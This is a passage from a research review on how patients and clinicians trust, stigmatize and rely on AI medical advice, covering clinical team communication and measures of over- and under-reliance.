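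Members of the public seem to rate medical advice lower when they believe AI was involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,280 participants read identical advice labelled as coming from an AI, a human physician or both. The researchers found a bias against AI even when a physician had supposedly supervised it.

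*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,502 American adults read advice from a licensed nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants considered the human nurse's advice more credible than that of either AI. But agreement with common sense mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. In one scenario, the counterintuitive advice was to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. This advice was accurate, but participants found it less credible than advice to seek emergency care.

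The researchers excluded participants who could not correctly identify the source, so everyone in the final sample had noticed the label. In ordinary use, some people would miss the label, so the effect would probably be smaller. The preference for a human also varied with skepticism of medicine. More skeptical participants tended to see the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

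Patients' intentions show the same pattern, but only weakly. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, participants had somewhat lower odds of saying they would follow a doctor's recommendation when the doctor had used AI rather than non-AI support. The odds ratio was 0.84 (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.99), so the true difference could be close to zero.

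A label can also make AI-written text seem better. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers rated the overall quality of AI-written advice a little under half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label (*d* = 0.47). The style of the writing also mattered. When the label was "AI," readers found expert-style advice more readable and less misleading than AI-style advice. Findings about financial advice may not apply to clinical advice, but this result suggests that a clinician who passes on a chatbot's answer as a specialist's opinion may give it undeserved credibility.

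Hiding the source of an answer shows how physicians judge its content. Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked 52 physicians to rank answers to questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum. Each question had one answer from a verified physician and two from AI systems, in random order and without names. Answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons.

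These physicians evidently had no objection to the way AI answers read. But they ranked the answers by preference, and Blankson did not check whether the preferred answer was the most accurate. The comparison was also with doctors writing on an internet forum, who may put less care into an answer than into a formal consultation. A Mayo Clinic study, *AI eConsults with General eConsults within DOM*, uses more realistic material. It compares notes from ordinary and AI-generated electronic consultations for general internal medicine patients, and has closed to enrollment.

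### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues described algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

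In 2019, Jennifer Logg and two colleagues reported the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation. Laypeople made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting.

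The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg's mostly had to rely on its reputation. Transactive memory theory allows for a loss of trust after a mistake, but not for a larger loss of trust in a machine than in a person with the same record. That difference may come from a belief that people learn from their mistakes and programs do not. The belief is reasonable for software that stays the same between updates.

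Algorithm aversion is strongest among people with high expertise and appears in 75 percent of studies of algorithmic advice, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. That percentage does not measure how strong the aversion was or whether the algorithm deserved more trust than it got.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a similar pattern among ear specialists and trainees. They first diagnosed ear disease from images, then saw an AI's recommendation and gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

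| Group | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their own | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 50 of 76 (65.8%) | 11 of 26 (42.3%) |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (79.7%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) |

The professors were the hardest to persuade, and when they rejected the AI's recommendation they were wrong more often than right. Across all groups, the final diagnosis was correct in 95.9 percent of the cases where clinicians accepted the recommendation. Clinicians probably missed some correct diagnoses because they distrusted the AI, but how many is unclear, because the AI could also have been wrong in some of the cases where they rejected its recommendation and got the diagnosis wrong. The figures also don't prove that the professors disliked machines, since they may have had more confidence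 in themselves and would have resisted a colleague just as often. Testing that would require presenting the same recommendations as a colleague's.

How good an AI looks also depends on the human it is compared with. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* reviewed earlier comparisons, including one in which AI-generated medical answers did better than a generalist physician's but not better than specialists'. In another, laypeople rated ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep as more helpful than sleep specialists' answers, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. The claim that people trust AI less than doctors is therefore too broad to test unless it specifies which people, which doctors and which question.

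Information about an AI's performance can outweigh other considerations. EndoAI (2026) described a survey in which patients chose between hypothetical visits for a rash, each involving AI-assisted diagnosis. The visits differed in six features, including whether a clinician was present and whether the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the AI. The AI's performance relative to physicians was most strongly associated with patients' choices. An AI that performed better than a specialist raised the probability of choosing a visit by about 33 percent. This fits the prediction that trust follows a track record, although the patients read about the record rather than experiencing it.

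### Do clinicians stop checking?

Clinicians who use AI generally say they check its answers, as did the knowledge workers Meske and colleagues interviewed. In interviews for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, health professionals described moderate trust that depended on the question, and none expressed complete trust or distrust. One compared the AI's output with other websites before deciding whether to believe it, and another searched recent literature for discrepancies.

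The physician quoted in the title of Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, described checking a chatbot's answer against what they already knew. This takes almost no time but works best on familiar subjects. On less familiar ones, comparing the answer with a second chatbot's may not help if both learned the same mistake.

One-off interviews cannot show whether clinicians check a tool's advice less as they come to trust it, because they record only what people say about their habits at the time. A better study would follow clinicians from their first week with a tool and record how often they opened the original scan or guideline. It should also include a human adviser with a similar track record, because a drop in checking that occurs with both would be ordinary transactive memory, in which team members rely on one another to know different things.

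### Why equal trust can be a mistake

Two advisers deserve equal trust only if they are equally accurate on the kind of case at hand. Suppose a physician is right 75 percent of the time on a certain type of case and consults two advisers, one who is right 90 percent of the time and one who is right 60 percent of the time. The physician cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, so follows 80 percent of the recommendations from each adviser and otherwise keeps the original judgment.

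| Adviser's accuracy | Physician's accuracy when adopting 80% of the advice | Best simple policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87% | Always follow the adviser (90%) |
| 60% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 63% | Ignore the adviser (75%) |

The same adoption rate is under-reliance on the better adviser, which loses three percentage points, and over-reliance on the worse one, which loses 12. A physician who treats the AI like any other consultant therefore misses some of its benefit if it is the better adviser, and would do better without it if it is the worse one. The nearly identical adoption rates among the internal medicine faculty could reflect good judgment or a failure to tell the sources apart, depending on how accurate each source was.

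Unequal trust can be just as mistaken. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although human experts had produced all of it, so the lower ratings did not reflect worse advice.

### How clinicians judge colleagues who use AI

Clinicians also judge each other by the sources they consult. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested this with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine in the United States. Each participant read one of three versions of a story in which a physician assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. The first version did not mention AI. In the second, the physician used generative AI as the main decision aid, and in the third, only to verify a decision.

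| Version of the story | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) | Healthcare experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| AI used to verify | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| AI used as main aid | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Participants rated the physician's clinical skill more than two points lower on a seven-point scale when AI was the main aid, even though the drug was the same as in the version without AI. Describing the AI as a check recovered a little over half of that loss. Participants still rated the technology slightly useful for ensuring accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7 on average), and they rated a version customized for their institution higher (4.96). Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Medical Economics (2025) that the stigma of using AI, rather than the technology, may be an obstacle to better care.

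Yang and colleagues discussed earlier evidence that people who seek advice of any kind can look less competent. Their experiment did not include a physician who telephoned a specialist, so it cannot separate a penalty for using AI from a penalty for needing help. The difference matters for a TMS, which depends on people asking each other questions. If physicians lost as much respect for calling a specialist as for using AI, the problem would be how the profession regards asking for help. Physicians consult specialists so routinely that they probably lose much less respect for it, but this remains to be tested.

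The results may also be dated, because Yang and colleagues ran the survey in August and September 2024, before most of the growth in American clinicians' use of OpenEvidence. They expected perceptions to change as AI use grew. The participants were volunteers from two hospitals, recruited through a mailing list of about 4,000 people, and clinicians with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond.

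*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports that patients make similar judgments. A team led by Penn State researchers recruited 135 American adults for an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex," a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a form of talking therapy and consulted an AI for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. A doctor who openly seeks a second opinion therefore risks losing standing when that opinion differs from their own, which is when it adds information.

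Physicians who expect such reactions have a reason not to mention the AI. If they keep quiet, their colleagues will credit them with the tool's good answers and blame them for its bad ones. The team's directory then becomes less accurate about both the physician and the tool.

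## How information moves when an AI joins the team

A team can know who knows what and still make a decision without using what one of them knows. Someone has to mention a relevant fact while it can still affect the plan, and the others have to take it seriously. This is harder because groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows and junior members often keep their doubts to themselves.

### Why groups neglect what only one member knows

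Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attributes that other students had rated as positive, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of the eight positive ones, a different two for each person. The members of each of these groups still had all the facts collectively, and the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

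Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion tended to strengthen first impressions. Where the experimenters had tilted the information toward B, 61 percent of members preferred B beforehand and 75 percent did afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that chose A all had at least two members who favored A from the start.

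This happens partly because people mention only some of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each member of a four-person team has a 30 percent chance of mentioning a fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76). Stasser and Titus also proposed that people recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer. Even a group that shares every fact can go wrong, because members may discount whatever contradicts their first choice.

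Physicians show the same bias. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases and found that the teams were more likely to bring up shared information than unshared information, and brought it up earlier. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) showed that this can cause diagnostic errors. They formed 24 teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student, who watched different versions of a video interview with an actor playing the patient. Teams gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when the crucial information appeared in only one version.

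Leaders can partly correct the bias. A second paper on physician teams, also titled *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), found that leaders asked more questions than other members and, as discussions went on, became more likely than the others to repeat unshared information. Diagnoses became more accurate when teams pooled unshared facts, but not when they pooled shared ones.

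In hospitals, the people with the least authority often know facts that the rest of the team doesn't. An intern interviewed for *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds* said that interns and registrars, who are doctors in training, often know more of the "on the floor stuff about the patient," while consultants bring understanding and experience. The leader's questions matter more if the intern is reluctant to volunteer information.

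### Why junior staff stay silent

Speaking up means openly questioning or contradicting what the team is saying or doing. In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) studied it with eight obstetrics residents at a Canadian simulation center. Each resident saw an abnormal fetal heart tracing that called for an urgent cesarean section. A more senior resident played the supervising physician and, following a script the eight did not know about, took no action.

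In interviews afterwards, some residents said they only reported the tracing and left the supervisor to interpret it. Others tried to steer the supervisor toward the right conclusion without openly disagreeing, and one avoided phrases as explicit as "this baby might die." The most forceful residents said they took steps toward surgery without the supervisor's support.

The residents said they held back because they felt the supervisor's power, doubted themselves while still learning, and feared a bad evaluation. Some also worried that the patient would lose confidence in the team. When persuasion failed, they told themselves that the decision was the supervisor's responsibility or that the case was less urgent than it had seemed. Some looked for allies among nurses and other colleagues.

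Eight residents from one program cannot show how common these reactions are. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, asked 1,013 oncology staff, mostly nurses, how they would respond to a colleague's error in four short scenarios. On average, 81 percent said they would probably speak up. The share fell to 45 percent in one version of a scenario about missed hand disinfection, and the two versions with the lowest ratings for speaking up both involved a senior doctor.

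Staff with managerial duties had lower odds than other staff of reporting discomfort (odds ratio 0.55) and higher odds of saying they would speak up (1.71). But both groups rated the potential harm to the patient almost identically, so those without managerial duties apparently recognized the danger just as well but were less comfortable saying so. Staff were predicting their behavior in imaginary situations, and people probably overestimate how readily they would challenge a senior doctor in a real one.

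### Could an AI source help?

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues proposed in *Human-AI teaming* (2023) that an AI source could help with both problems. It may hold information that nobody on the team has, and its output does not depend on rank or friendship. A junior clinician can also point to the AI's data for support when raising a doubt, much as the residents looked for allies, and this may feel safer than relying on personal judgment.

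How much new information an AI adds depends on where its data come from. A ventilator measures the patient's breathing directly and may register a change before anyone notices it. An LLM that summarizes the health record works from facts the whole team could already read. It may remind the team of a neglected entry, but it may also repeat what everyone knows and so make the bias worse.

The team must also bring the AI's information into the discussion. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, warned that this information may never come up if people do not know to ask for it. For example, a reading that only one nurse has seen on a screen remains unshared until the nurse mentions it.

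### Forty-five ICU teams and a ventilator

Bienefeld and colleagues tested their proposal with 180 ICU physicians and nurses at a large Swiss teaching hospital. They randomly assigned the participants to 45 teams of four, none of which had worked together before. Each team treated a mannequin in one of three simulated emergencies: a heart attack with a disturbed heart rhythm, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock.

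The "AI agent" was a self-adjusting ventilator, called Autovent in the paper, that used data such as the patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. It was not a diagnostic system, and teams could diagnose and treat the patient without the information it held. Team members consulted it by searching its screens and looking for patterns in the data, often while changing its settings. All participants had used the machine for at least six months, and the average was almost three years.

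A trained observer who did not know the study's hypotheses coded the recordings, and a second observer coded a tenth of them as a check. The coding covered 9,850 events and five behaviors: consulting a colleague, consulting the AI, using other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up. Two physicians scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist. The researchers then split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

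The two groups of teams showed each behavior about equally often. Lower-performing teams consulted the AI slightly more (19.1 times per 20 minutes, compared with 16.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Bienefeld and colleagues focused mainly on what people did immediately after consulting the AI or a colleague.

They used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether behavior B follows behavior A more often than chance would produce. In an invented example, an observer records 1,000 pairs of consecutive events. In 200 pairs the first event is someone consulting the AI, and in 100 pairs the second is someone speaking up. If the two behaviors were unrelated, speaking up would follow consultation about 20 times (200 × 100 ÷ 1,000). Suppose it does so 30 times. A common formula compares the extra 10 with the variation expected by chance:

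*z* = (30 − 20) / √(20 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.6

Here 0.8 is the share of pairs that do not begin with consultation, and 0.9 is the share that do not end with speaking up. A *z* above 1.96 means B follows A significantly more often than expected by chance, and a *z* below −1.96 means significantly less often.

| First behavior | Next behavior | *z*, higher-performing teams | *z*, lower-performing teams |
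|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the AI | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consulting a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In higher-performing teams, people were more likely than chance to propose a hypothesis or speak up right after someone consulted the ventilator. In lower-performing teams, neither pattern was significant. In both groups, the two behaviors were less common than expected after someone consulted a colleague. The paper describes all four of these negative results as significant, although one of them, −1.92, narrowly misses the paper's threshold for significance.

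### How strong is the evidence?

Bienefeld and colleagues concluded that higher-performing teams were more likely than lower-performing ones to follow an AI consultation with a new hypothesis. For the lower-performing teams, the reported *z* of 1.55 gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.12, which is not significant, although the paper prints *p* = 0.012, which would be. Five of the paper's other seven *p*-values also seem to be miscalculated. They match the height of the normal curve at *z* instead of the area in its tails. Correcting those five does not move any of them across the usual 0.05 threshold.

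A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. A rough check is to compare the *z*-values directly. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2.

- For new hypotheses, (3.01 − 1.55) / √2 ≈ 1.0.
- For speaking up, (5.09 − 0.87) / √2 ≈ 3.0.

Chance alone often produces a difference as large as the first, but seldom one as large as the second. Only the contrast in speaking up looks solid, and even that may be weaker than it seems, because the analysis pooled events from all the teams in each group as if they were independent. Events within one team tend to resemble each other, so a few outspoken teams could have produced much of the pattern. If this clustering made the variance of the *z*-values about 2.3 times as large, the speaking-up contrast would be only borderline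 significant.

Splitting the teams at the median is another difficulty, because it groups a team just above the middle with the best one. It could also confuse performance with the type of emergency. If one emergency was easier than the others, teams that got it would be more common in the higher-performing group. The type of emergency could affect behaviour too, since a collapsed lung, for example, gives people good reason to look at the ventilator and then contradict a colleague. In the paper's example of speaking up, a clinician rejects a proposed heart diagnosis because the ventilator shows very shallow breaths and one lung sounds unclear.

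The study was also observational, as Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledged, so it cannot show that consulting the AI caused anyone to speak up. Skilled clinicians may both know which screen to check and be quicker to challenge a mistake. Randomly giving some teams access to the ventilator's data would help separate these explanations.

The analysis counted only the very next event, so the results for colleagues do not necessarily mean that talking to people suppresses ideas. A nurse who asks when the patient's heart slowed may ask two more questions before suggesting a diagnosis. Because questions often come in runs like this, other behaviors will follow any one question less often than chance predicts, even if the questions eventually lead to a good hypothesis.

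Comparing the AI with other equipment would be especially useful. The observers coded glances at ordinary monitors separately, but the hypothesis tests compared the AI only with colleagues. If people also spoke up more after checking an ordinary monitor, the explanation would be that fresh measurements prompt doubts, and the ventilator's AI would contribute little to the effect.

### Speaking up with the AI and against it

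Bienefeld and colleagues worried that people might "hide behind the technology" when they speak up. Staff who got used to citing the machine might stop voicing their own equally valid doubts or trying to overcome their fear of speaking candidly.

In the obstetrics simulation, some residents felt they had done their duty once they had reported the fetal heart tracing, even though the supervisor did nothing. A nurse who says that the ventilator shows low volumes may likewise have reported a number without saying that the plan is wrong. In an emergency, attributing a doubt to a machine is still better than staying silent, but it would not help with concerns that no machine measures, such as whether the patient would want the treatment.

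An AI can also make it harder for a resident to challenge a senior physician's mistake. Suppose an attending proposes a treatment, a diagnostic tool recommends the same one, and a resident disagrees. The resident now has to contradict both a senior physician and a system that the hospital paid for. One of the obstetrics residents explained their hesitation by saying "maybe it's because I'm actually wrong." Agreement between the attending and an AI would probably strengthen that doubt, and it should if the AI is usually right and reached its answer independently. The agreement should count for much less if the AI relied mainly on the attending's own notes.

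The ventilator study did not test this situation, because its definition of speaking up covered doubts about what other team members said or did, and the ventilator did not recommend diagnoses for anyone to reject. Shaikh and Eppich begin their paper with an imagined operation in 2030, in which an AI suggests a course of action and some of the surgical team disagree. They say the science of teams that include AI is in its infancy.

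A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would give a junior clinician evidence that the team's plan is wrong and randomly vary whether an AI supports the plan, opposes it or offers no opinion. They would also need cases in which the plan is right, because otherwise a tool that encouraged people to object to everything would look like a success. Experiments that give wrong AI advice to clinicians working alone cannot answer the question, because those clinicians have no colleagues to contradict.

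### Clinical groups that use language models

Few studies have observed whole clinical groups using an LLM. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025) noted in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* that researchers often overlook how several clinicians use AI together. The existing studies are small, and the closest to an experiment on team discussion involved students.

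Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, studied 41 final-year students in Finland. The students worked in eight existing teams, and the researchers randomly gave four of them access to ChatGPT. All the teams worked through 18 trauma scenarios that combined questions with practical tasks. The researchers gave no instructions on using the model, and the students wrote to it in Finnish.

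Students with ChatGPT talked less. In several scenarios they turned to the laptop or read ChatGPT's answers in silence, and they often deferred to it without much discussion or checking. On a five-point scale for teamwork, facilitators gave all four teams without ChatGPT a 5 and the teams with it 3, 3, 4 and 5 (*p* = 0.08). Using ChatGPT did not consistently slow the teams down, probably because they read its answers during time they would otherwise have spent talking.

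The teams without ChatGPT answered correctly in 67 of 72 attempts (93 percent), and the teams with it in 60 of 72 (83 percent). This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). On the question of when a patient needs chest surgery after doctors have inserted a drain, all four teams without ChatGPT were right and all four teams with it were wrong. The teams with ChatGPT did better on one question, about the anatomy of the lower leg.

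With only four teams on each side, one unusual team could change the results considerably. The facilitators could also see which teams had the laptop, and their teamwork scale had not been validated. The students used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date, and found its answers vague and sometimes wrong. A current model would probably have given much better answers, but it might not have restored the conversation, because students have even less reason to debate an answer when the source is usually right.

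When team members talk to each other less, the team can miss information even if the AI's answer is correct. The head of nursing education at one of the ICUs that Bienefeld and colleagues studied said it would be great if nurses could check with an AI at the bedside and then act, instead of waiting for a physician. That could spare patients a delay, but a nurse who asks a physician about a drug also tells the physician that the patient may need it. If the nurse asks an AI instead, the physician may not find out until later, unless the system notifies them.

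Researchers have studied LLMs more in tumor boards, where several specialties meet to agree on cancer treatment. Most of these studies compare the model's recommendation with the board's. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (2025) did this for 100 patients and found substantial agreement (κ = 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026) found that one model largely agreed with the board, while a more cautious one agreed less. High agreement suggests that a model is competent on routine cases, but a model that always agreed with the board would add nothing to its decisions. The comparisons also do not show what board members would have said to each other with the model in the meeting.

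In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) came closer by presenting LLM advice at a working board in Mainz, Germany. They gave the registration documents of 17 patients to two small models running on an ordinary laptop. The board discussed each case as usual and reached a decision before seeing the models' recommendations. An ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model's recommendation revealed something members had overlooked or misjudged.

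The board changed one of its 17 recommendations (6 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 0 to 29 percent). It added a follow-up examination after one model flagged a secondary finding on a scan that nobody had followed up. The finding was already in the patient's file, so the model helped by drawing attention to it.

The models also neglected information, sometimes including earlier radiotherapy that was plainly recorded in the documents. Board members judged that one model's advice contained potentially hazardous information in 27 percent of their ratings, and the other's in 17 percent. These were small models that could run without sending patient data outside the hospital, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems available in 2026.

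Buhr and colleagues could not measure how an LLM affects a board's discussion, because the main discussion was over before anyone saw the models' advice. This order kept the models from influencing how the specialists shared information. It may also have made good advice easier to dismiss, since the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment seldom abandoned a candidate most of their group already favored.

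## How to measure the influence of AI advice

The tumor board in Mainz reached each decision before it saw the language models' recommendations, so the researchers could tell what the advice changed. Psychologists who study advice use the same order in a judge-advisor system, in which a person answers, receives advice and then gives a final answer. If researchers also know the correct answer, they can count how often the advice helped or did harm.

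*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty of them used this before-and-after design. Most participants were lay people or online workers, so researchers have developed these measures largely outside medicine.

### Harmful and helpful switches

When a judgment has only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows cancer, each case falls into one of four groups.

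| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgment right** | Both agree on the right answer | Adopting the advice is a harmful switch |
| **First judgment wrong** | Adopting the advice is a helpful switch | Both agree on the wrong answer |

A harmful switch changes a correct first judgment to a wrong one, and a helpful switch does the reverse. Two error rates follow from the table:

- Over-reliance rate = harmful switches ÷ cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong
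- Under-reliance rate = wrong first judgments kept ÷ cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured how often people respond correctly to advice. Their "relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer, which equals one minus the under-reliance rate. Their "relative self-reliance" is the share of cases in which people keep a right first answer against wrong advice, which equals one minus the over-reliance rate. A clinician who always chose correctly between their first answer and the advice would score 1 on both.

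Both measures leave out cases where the first judgment and the advice agree. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell in such cases whether people relied on the AI or on themselves.

The two scores need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict adopted it in 29.6 percent of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right. They kept 71.9 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they adopted wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as right advice. The researchers took the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but people who switched at random in 29 percent of disagreements would have scored about the same.

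### A thousand cases

In an invented example, a clinician working alone gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. An AI is right in 90 percent of cases, and its errors are independent of the clinician's.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right at first** | 720 | 80 |
| **Clinician wrong at first** | 180 | 20 |

The clinician adopts the AI's answer in 60 percent of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, adding 108 correct answers. The clinician also adopts it in 30 percent of the 80 cases where only the clinician is right, losing 24. The number of correct answers rises from 800 to 884, but 24 patients are worse off than if the clinician had not seen the advice.

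Always following the AI would give 900 correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so this clinician's reliance is not appropriate. With the same 24 losses, the clinician would have to adopt correct advice in at least 125 of the 180 cases to meet that definition.

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a clinician can tell good advice from bad. The AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, so a clinician who settled each one by tossing a coin would average 850 correct answers. The gain also shrinks if the clinician and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. If both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, and each kept the same overall accuracy, the clinician's habits would produce 84 helpful switches and 12 harmful ones, for a total of 872 correct answers.

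### The same harm, five percentages

Researchers can report the 24 harmful switches in very different ways, depending on what they divide by.

| Denominator | Cases | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first and AI wrong | 80 | 30% |
| AI wrong | 100 | 24% |
| Clinician changed the answer | 132 | 18.2% |
| Clinician right at first | 800 | 3% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 2.4% |

The 30 percent figure measures how often clinicians abandon a right answer when the AI gives wrong advice. The 2.4 percent figure measures how often patients are harmed this way, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Both are useful, but a hospital that compared one tool's 30 percent with another's 2.4 percent would draw the wrong conclusion.

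Rates described in similar words can still differ in this way. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an experiment outside medicine, divides harmful switches by all trials on which participants were right at first. In the example above, this calculation would give 3 percent. But the AI in this experiment recommended a wrong answer whenever the participant's first answer was right, so the paper's rate corresponds to the 30 percent figure.

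Real clinical data show the same spread. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Endoscopists changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one 20 times. That is 1.9 percent of the 1,034 decisions, 16.4 percent of the 122 changed diagnoses, or 28.6 percent of the 70 cases in which the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong.

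These denominators are easy to mix up. According to the paper's abstract, 9 percent of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. In the paper's tables, however, that 9 percent is 11 of the 122 changes, and those 11 went from correct to incorrect although the AI was correct. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 (4.4 percent) became incorrect.

Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in this study. Roser and colleagues calculated that endoscopists disregarded correct advice in 16 percent of all decisions. But in the 240 cases where the endoscopists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept the wrong diagnosis 154 times, or 64 percent of the time.

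The definition of over-reliance varies too. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older approach, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have been wrong anyway. In the thousand-case example, this approach counts the 24 harmful switches plus the 20 cases where the clinician and the AI were both wrong, so the over-reliance rate is 44 percent of the AI's 100 errors. The under-reliance rate is 8 percent, or 72 of the 900 cases where the AI was right. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definitions, the same clinician over-relies in 30 percent of the relevant cases and under-relies in 40 percent. A researcher using the older definitions would therefore probably warn this clinician against trusting the AI, while one using the newer definitions might recommend trusting it more.

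### Too much reliance or too little

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, objected to judging over-reliance by the outcomes of individual cases. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors in such experiments often find that most come from accepting wrong advice.

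Guo and colleagues instead measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. The invented clinician does so in 132 of 260 disagreements, or 51 percent. A clinician who could not tell which answer was right should follow the AI in all 260, because it is right in most of them. A clinician who could always tell would follow it only in the 180 where it is right, or 69 percent. The invented clinician relies too little on the AI by either standard, despite the 24 harmful switches.

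They also measure separately how much accuracy clinicians lose by following the AI too often or too seldom, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. A clinician who always chose the better of the two answers would get 980 cases right, 96 more than the actual 884. A clinician who followed the AI 132 times, but only when it was right, would get 932 right. Following the AI in the wrong cases therefore accounts for 48 of the 96 lost cases, and following it too seldom accounts for the other 48.

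Following AI advice too often and following it on the wrong questions are separate problems that may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it slightly too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix that.

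### The weight of advice

Many clinical judgments are numbers, such as a drug dose or a patient's risk of cancer, and a clinician can move part of the way toward the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a sample are tumor cells. An AI advises 60 percent, and the pathologist settles on 50. The weight of the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5, so the pathologist moved halfway toward the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

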